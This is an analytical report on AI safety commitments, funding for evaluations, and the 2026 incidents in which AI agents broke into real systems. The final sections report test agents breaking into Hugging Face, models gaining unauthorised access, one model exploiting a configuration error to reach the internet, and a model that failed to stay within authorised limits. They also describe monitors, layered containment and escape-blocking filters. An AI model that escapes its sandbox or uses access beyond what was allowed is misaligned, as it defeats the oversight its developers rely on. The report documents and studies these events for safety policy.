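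Removing the penalty is one way to relieve the pressure. Another is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company would still have an incentive to argue that its model was safe, but it could not make the final decision. A trigger based on computing power has drawbacks, but it would leave even less to judgement.

### Goals the company expects to reach

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is "ambitious but achievable". The filters met that description, but security against states did not. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. The early policies were instead based on what would keep the risk low. He had assumed that companies would object to goals they could not reach, or would find a solution later.

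Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends stronger measures for the industry, such as SL4 security against theft by states. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements it could lower if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

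Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". It can change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to reach them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its own staff can use. If Anthropic considers the overall risk high, it must say so in the report. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models would pose the risk anyway, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

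An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. Anthropic must delay if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards that it has not matched.

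Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, so it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to define.

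The clause about a lead could help if Anthropic's own model N+1 were far ahead of everything else, because the company has promised to delay in that situation. But it may not have clear evidence about models that rivals keep secret, and according to the appendix, it will often have too little information. If a rival made the jump, the clause would not apply. Anthropic's remaining plans for highly capable models include security research, detailed logs of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and outside review, none of which requires it to stop.

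Some protections against a jump take years and might fail, so a company that follows a rule of setting only achievable goals will tend to leave them out. Anthropic partly avoids this by setting itself the goal of starting and completing "moonshot" research projects on security. It can meet that goal whether or not the research succeeds, and it had launched the first project by April 2026.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They value the new reports, especially the information on internal models. But they worry that Anthropic still largely assesses itself and that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open.

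They also think Anthropic could have promised more without making its promises depend on its rivals. It could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would burden the company far less than a pause and be easier for outsiders to check.

### Whether the promise ever bound anyone

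Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. He argues that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A pause then depends mostly on whether its leaders still want one when the time comes.

He points to an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only been describing the policy's conditions, not claiming that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares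 them.

According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

People seem to have relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that it played some role in recruitment. He disputes the point about regulation, because he thinks the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. But he concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgement by making the promise sound so firm.

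Habryka describes another kind of harm. When he warned people that China would steal the weights of any really powerful American model, some answered that preventing this must be possible because Anthropic had committed to it. He believes they would have chosen different strategies if they had known how unrealistic the commitment was. If he is right, a promise that a company can't keep can make other people less careful, even if the company means well.

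Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says that the policy always allowed revisions, and that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, recommended an escape clause when it first proposed such policies in 2023. He worked on that proposal and says that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. Habryka says that Karnofsky has been consistent about this, unlike other people at the company.

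Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, since this revision took about a year of hard work. He thinks people should judge changes on their merits. If they treat every weakening of a commitment as dishonourable, he argues, companies will be afraid to correct their mistakes or to make promises at all.

Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only enforcement the promise had. A company that expects no anger when it withdraws a promise has little reason to keep it. Yet he and Habryka both think Anthropic was right to announce the change openly. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says it would have been strange for the company to pause just because it had once made a bad promise. They object mainly to Anthropic having made the promise and benefited from it.

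The promise was weakly binding, judging by the consequences of withdrawing it. Withdrawing it took Anthropic a year of internal work, and the company lost the trust of some of the people who had taken the promise most seriously. But no regulator, court or customer could stop the company, and investors do not seem to have minded much. Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

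### A delay without a promise

Nine months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

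Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security work during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. EconoTimes' report on Anthropic's October roadmap, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), adds that the company is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

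Anthropic's delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be careful without a rigid promise. It also weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to delay. But the delay is short, and Anthropic chose it while the whole industry was under pressure after break-ins by AI agents. A promise to pause is most useful when a company would rather continue, and the delay does not show what Anthropic would do in that situation.

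In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei describes the delays as costly, but six weeks is much shorter than the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

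### Rivals and the price of keeping a promise

The promise got plenty of attention. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large AI developers to publish such frameworks. This is strong evidence against the idea that people ignore precommitments because they earn no credit. Anthropic got credit for its promise, including from people it wanted to hire, years before it would have had to keep that promise.

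But it was mostly the paperwork that spread. Karnofsky says that no regulation has come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. He has found that governments are much more willing to require things companies already do. Mowshowitz notes that this is also a reason not to drop commitments, since a practice no company follows is less likely to become law.

Delay does not explain the outcome well either, because the promise was quick to write and took effect at once. Cost explains more, but how much a pause would cost Anthropic depended on what its rivals did. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could afford whether or not rivals adopted them, and withdrew the requirements that would have let competitors overtake it. It still promises to delay, but mainly when it is well ahead or its competitors are equally careful. A company that objected only to the expense of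 pausing would have had little reason to keep that promise, although Anthropic gives up nothing by keeping it in the policy until those conditions arise.

The history also fits time inconsistency. Anthropic made the promise when the most dangerous models seemed far off, and withdrew it when they seemed close. But the company had also learned that its thresholds were ambiguous and that governments were not going to help soon. Karnofsky's position complicates both explanations, since he says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on. For him at least, the new policy openly states a view he had held since 2023.

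Competition therefore best explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise, and weak enforcement made the withdrawal possible. More money for AI safety research would not have changed either. A law covering every leading developer could have addressed both, but someone would still have had to decide when a model had crossed the threshold for a pause.

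## Capability evaluations and where the field's money went

Anthropic's promise to pause depended on capability evaluations. Companies with similar policies needed them too, as did governments that wanted to check on those companies. Evaluations have since received far more recorded funding than chip controls or research on SL5 security. But the figures don't show that evaluations received most of the field's money, and the people who run them also report shortages.

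### Who pays for evaluations

In 2022, Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, the group that became METR, to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their users, followed in 2023. Outside testers began to examine models such as GPT-4 and Claude before release. Britain and the United States set up government testing institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Companies need evaluations to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so each new framework added to the demand for them.

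Developers do much of this testing themselves and also pay outsiders to do it. Governments test models through their institutes, and philanthropists support independent groups that the institutes rely on. Laws now add to the demand for testing. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and under the European Union's code of practice, developers should proceed with a model only if they have determined that its large-scale risks are acceptable, which is hard to do without testing it.

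The EU's AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge also describes an order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs the US government to test advanced models for hacking abilities before release, and developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access.

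Legal deadlines make evaluations easier to fund. Founders Pledge paid two groups to develop tests of manipulation for the AI Office before the office's August deadline, and could tell its donors why the money was urgent. No regulator has set a deadline for companies to reach SL5.

### What makes a result legible

METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-known measure of AI progress from a safety organisation. METR collects tasks, many of them in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate on that curve is 50%.

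In a simplified version of the curve, a model with a time horizon of *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). If *h* is 60 minutes, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR also estimates from the data how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than a year later. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The result is legible because a reader with no technical training can see that the second model handles much longer tasks and knows who measured it.

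Some evaluations also lead to changes that a funder can cite. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, which later gave FAR.AI $500,000.

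Grant rules can favour work that produces regular results. *Grants*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an institute fund that offers up to £200,000 per project. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports, and expects grantees to report progress against performance metrics. An evaluation team can report new tests or newly tested models every few weeks. A team trying to get a security feature into a chip for 2029 may have little to report for a year, although it could set milestones for designs and prototypes.

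### Habryka's 60%

In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Habryka then argued that AI safety had relied too heavily on evaluations and commitments. About three years earlier, he said, the field had to choose between two plans. One was to persuade governments that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should limit the computing power companies could use to train models. The other was to develop evaluations, then get companies and governments to commit to safeguards that depended on the results. Most of the field's resources, he said, went into the second plan, and evaluations became the most popular and prestigious work in AI safety.

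When someone questioned this, Habryka guessed that about 60% of talent and funding outside the AI companies had moved to such plans. Nobody has verified that figure. A limit on training computation is a jump-robust measure, so if Habryka is right, evaluations took people and money away from such a measure as well as growing faster than it.

Barnes rejected part of this account, saying that METR had not drawn many experienced people away from other work, since only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant named 14 people at METR, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. Barnes replied that several had come straight from university or from other kinds of work. The two sides could only guess what these people would have done without METR,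 so it is unclear how many METR took from other projects.

Others thought Habryka had overlooked research on reducing the risk from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and that METR and Apollo had moved away at least a year earlier from the strategy he described. Karnofsky questioned whether the other plan had ever been realistic, because he had seen almost no political appetite for limits on the size of training runs. If he was right, more money for that plan might have achieved little.

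The published figure closest to Habryka's guess is for Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to an analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, 68% of the $28 million in 2024 technical safety grants recorded in Open Philanthropy's database (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks. But Open Philanthropy put its technical safety spending that year at about $50 million. If none of the unrecorded money went to evaluations, their share was only 38%. Both percentages cover one donor in one year and leave out governance work and people's careers, which Habryka included.

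### A dataset of 323 events

A dataset published in July 2026 covers much more of the field. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including the founding of organisations, major papers and grants. Its compiler sorted them into 18 directions, such as evaluations, governance and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model). The 79 funding entries total about $764 million. The compiler kept venture capital, pledges and donors' yearly totals separate wherever they might overlap, to avoid double counting.

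Field-building, which includes training programmes and new institutions, received the most, at $326 million. Evaluations received $96.7 million, or about 13% of the total, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Most of that came from governments:

| Source of money for evaluations | Amount (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 |
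| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation | $10.0 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropists | $9.2 |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 |

Governments account for $76 million of the total, or 79%, so philanthropists' wish for visible results can explain only a small part of it, though politicians and officials may want visible results too.

These totals depend heavily on how the compiler classified a few large entries. The Canadian and Australian amounts are multi-year programme budgets, and the institutes do more than test models. The £100 million that Britain promised its taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, counts as field-building, although UK AISI is one of the world's main testers of AI models. Counting that entry, worth about $125 million, as evaluations would raise the evaluations total to $222 million, or 29% of all the funding.

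The dataset's figure of $1.5 million for Open Philanthropy is also far below the $19 million in the analysis of its 2024 grants, because the dataset breaks down only some of its giving by direction. So the dataset is good evidence that funding for evaluations rose sharply from 2024, but weak evidence of their share of the field's funding.

The compiler gives no funding total for model weight security or chip controls. Security appears mainly in the separate count of venture capital. Four AI security companies, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, raised a total of $218.5 million. Investors expect to profit because businesses will pay to protect their AI software, so the money mostly funds ordinary security rather than work on SL5.

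The dataset doesn't list the 2024 flexHEG grants separately because its compiler recorded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) by yearly total. Those totals are also uncertain, since the dataset has $24 million for 2024 while the fund's own chart shows $41 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The missing categories may mean that few people fund this work, or just that the compiler grouped it with something else.

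The dataset also leaves out a lot of money. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists donors whose AI safety giving in 2025 adds up to about $566 million, with some double counting. The dataset includes only $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, counting government money.

Manifund's own database, Trace, covers more than 4,500 grants totaling $2.8 billion. It is better for finding individual grants, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, which may be wrong, and that some totals are guesses. Adding up the grants by label would therefore not reliably show how much goes to security or hardware either.

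### Money and papers

The July dataset's compiler concluded that funding and scientific attention are systematically mismatched. The clearest example was interpretability, which had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its funding. The compiler calculated the expected number by multiplying interpretability's funding by the field's average number of papers per dollar.

Interpretability received only $1.04 million in recorded grants. At the average rate per paper, it would have received about $38 million, or roughly 37 times as much. But this comparison leaves out the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised from investors, and the money AI companies spend on interpretability research by their own staff. The missing money could easily account for most of the gap, so the 37-fold difference mainly shows that grants are a poor guide to who pays for interpretability.

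Evaluations produced close to the average number of papers per dollar, while governance had more money than expected from its number of papers. Neither result shows which direction is neglected. Making a data centre more secure may produce no papers, and a direction with few papers per dollar may still do a great deal of good.

Papers are a better test of the claim that journals favour gradualist work. Another project used an AI model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. The 2026 figures exclude one conference that had not yet taken place. AI safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so leading conferences have become much more receptive to AI safety.

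Only 55 of the safety papers, or 2.4%, were about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Another 942, or 40%, were about training models to behave as intended, attacking models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), or building safeguards. Most of this work is gradualist, and none of the project's 17 categories is for secure chips or model weights. That fits the claim about journals, but specialists in secure hardware usually publish elsewhere. Many evaluations also appear in company reports and blog posts, so the conference figures understate the amount of testing.

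### Recent grants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. Its latest round, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Judging by their titles, seven of the projects involve tests, benchmarks or red-teaming, mostly for biological and cyber risks. None of the titles mentions chip controls or the protection of model weights.

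Founders Pledge made five grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds went to evaluations, including $63,000 for a public dashboard for comparing test results. The rest went to groups that coordinate work on AI policy or defend Britain's AI safety institutions. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to double its research staff to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its work includes finding weaknesses in AI systems and developing ways to check companies' safety claims.

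Much of the money funds work other than evaluations and measures built for a sudden capability jump. The UK government announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund led by UK AISI, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The grants support research on keeping AI systems under human control, and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, according to UK AISI. Some of that research could still be useful after a capability jump if it led to methods that work on far more capable systems.

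Tallinn, who paid for much of the work on flexHEGs, continues to support measures that don't depend on gradual progress. His priorities include hardware controls, off-switches and speed limits for AI, according to Manifund. SFF, which he founded and funds, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that let one another inspect their security. The prize is meant to reduce risks such as a model escaping from the sealed environment where its developers test it.

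Tallinn shows that a philanthropist can choose work that would hold up in a sudden capability jump, even if it is slow to produce results. But he provides so much of the money that a change in his priorities could leave such projects without support. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances most of Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a funder in SFF's main 2026 round. SFF recommended $63 million in grants in that round, but the total covers many kinds of work, so the increase doesn't show that spending on chip controls went up.

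### Spending that nobody can count

AI companies don't publish separate budgets for evaluations and for protecting model weights, and either could be larger than all the grants in the July dataset combined. A company with 300 security staff who each cost $500,000 a year, for example, would spend $150 million a year on them, which is more than the dataset's total for evaluations across all years.

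The balance inside companies might therefore be the reverse of that in public grants. But most security staff protect the company from ordinary thieves and hackers, so even a published security budget wouldn't show how much goes to defending against attacks by states. Evaluation budgets would be just as hard to interpret, because developers also test their models for commercial reasons. A test of programming ability, for example, can reveal a danger and also help sell the model.

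Philanthropic records have gaps too. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate security from the other two. Its public database also omits some very large grants, according to Manifund. One of these was a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was expected to give about $250 million in 2026, but by November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

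Even good funding records can use categories too broad to show how much went to each kind of work. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of SFF's roughly $34 million went to AI in 2025, but a total for AI includes both tests and chip controls. Comparing the two would require reading every grant and judging how well each project would survive a capability jump.

### What specialists want more of

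Surveys can avoid part of this problem by asking where additional money should go. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on risks to humanity's survival surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. They agreed most about the risk that people could use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to spend more on that risk.

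The organisers also asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, and pressure on companies came top. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. This ranking counts somewhat against the claim that the field's leaders prefer technical work with visible results, since the effects of advocacy are often hard to measure. But it doesn't show that they want more measures that would withstand a sudden capability jump, because advocacy can support almost any policy. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it much more money.

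The summit's participants broadly agreed that existing evaluations and company safety frameworks were necessary but insufficient. They also thought a shortage of skilled people was holding the field back more than a shortage of money. If they are right, extra money might help evaluations or chip security only slowly, because someone would first have to train or recruit the staff.

These answers come from a small and unusual group, invited to a summit for people already worried about existential risk. Before answering, some had read essays arguing for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power. The organisers replied that many respondents would already have formed their own views, and that many had probably completed the survey before reading much. A critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. He also thought the question was ambiguous, because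 some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted for everything to grow.

A 2025 survey by IAPS, an American think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by how important each area was and how much progress researchers could make. Several kinds of evaluation ranked near the top, including tests for biological and cyber risks. So at least some experts favour evaluations because they think the work is valuable, whether or not it earns credit. However, the ranking favours research that can progress quickly over slower work, which is the kind commonly said to be neglected.

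### Shortages among evaluators

Funding has grown, but it has not met every need for testing. Founders Pledge describes the EU, British and American testing bodies as small teams that need to expand quickly and depend on outside experts for basic parts of their work. It says the AI Office is legally required to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity to do so. Google is the only major AI company whose published safety framework treats manipulation as a formal category of risk.

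Even completed tests can be hard to use. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers use different settings. They don't record those settings, so governments can't tell whether one model is more dangerous than another or was just tested differently. Fixing this may cost little compared with the tests, and the $63,000 grant for a dashboard was an attempt to do so.

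The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 latest recipients from more than 100 proposals. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but researchers could probably have done more testing with more money. So evaluations may be neglected even if they have received more money than measures built for a sudden capability jump.

METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

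The simplified curve shows why such measurements fail. Suppose METR's hardest tasks take a person 16 hours. On ten such tasks, a model with a time horizon of 64 hours would complete eight on average, and a model with a horizon of 128 hours would complete about nine. Luck alone can easily produce a difference of one task, so METR could miss a doubling of the time horizon.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create. If three experts each spent 80 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it would cost $24,000. Timing 100 such tasks would cost $2.4 million, about twice what Founders Pledge gave to all five of its projects. Longer tasks would also make the measure more robust to a capability jump, but only if they were ready before the new model was. METR would therefore have to pay for months of work on tasks that no current model could complete.

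## What changed after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

If prevention is underfunded because its results are invisible, then a visible failure should bring more money and attention to safety measures built for a sudden capability jump. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 provide a test of this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

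The earliest of Anthropic's failures happened in April, and the company did not notice for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. It began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

### Pauses at OpenAI

In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which tasks could resume.

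On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, restarting on 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller runs continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

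OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing power. When a top-priority alert reaches staff, they are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a team that runs models on 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more to monitor them. This is a large recurring expense, and it produces no visible result when nothing goes wrong.

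A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

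The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. The SL5 Task Force allows six months for the switch to SL5, even for a company that has prepared for it, so OpenAI could not have made the switch during these pauses.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

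### Security work that Anthropic had already begun

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. Those tests and most of the training had resumed by then.

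Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, configuring the test environment correctly. It added stronger isolation, rules for outside testers, and a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape that environment.

Extra layers of safety measures help a great deal against current models. Suppose a model gets past each of four layers 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, it gets past all four only once in 10,000 attempts. But a much more capable model that gets past each layer 60% of the time would get past all four in about 13% of attempts. Layering is therefore somewhat robust to a capability jump, though less so if one method defeats several layers.

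Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of a company-wide security drive that began in early April, before any of the summer's disclosures. But press coverage such as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as one of the changes that followed the incidents. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

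If the engineers cost $500,000 a year each and stayed for three months, the move used about $19 million of staff time, more than four times the total of the 2024 flexHEG grants. Researchers also moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

The drive included some of the measures described by either company that are most robust to a sudden capability jump. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes restrict weak and strong models, although a strong model may find a way around them.

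This suggests that companies sometimes invest in prevention before a public failure. Anthropic's security team acted because Mythos, its newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because staff were using far more AI agents than existing controls could handle. But the team was reacting to a model it could already observe, and a sudden jump in capability might not have left it three months to catch up. The team also overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the July disclosures originated.

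### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could matter. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release, but incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a company can also check whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings.

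Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and office space, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove specific information, such as customer data, and METR can tell the public that it has done so.

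Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz hopes they are a first step towards that level of access.

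The relationship was already tense. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, objects that six people can check only a small part of what a large AI company does. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He thinks the real test is whether the number of evaluators grows as models improve.

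In a capability jump, embedded evaluators could learn about model N+1 while it was still secret and warn the public sooner than testers who see only finished models. But they would still need time to study the model, and neither company has given them the power to stop a training run.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four kinds of oversight:

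- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The accord's four commitments also leave out chip controls, the protection of model weights against states, and any level of danger at which a company must stop.

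At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules. Writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law would be harder to abandon than Anthropic's old promise to pause, but it would still need capability evaluations to show when its requirements applied.

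### Mostly quick repairs

| Response | Kind | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Quick repair | Training resumed each time within weeks |
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring | Quick repair, partly jump-robust | Now a condition of its riskiest research |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary delay | OpenAI can reverse it at any time |
| Anthropic's pauses and new test defences | Quick repair, partly jump-robust | Most work resumed by 31 August |
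| Anthropic's move of 150 engineers | Temporary security drive, partly jump-robust | Began before the incidents; most teams finished by early summer |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary commitment | Work began at Anthropic in October; OpenAI signed agreements in November |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

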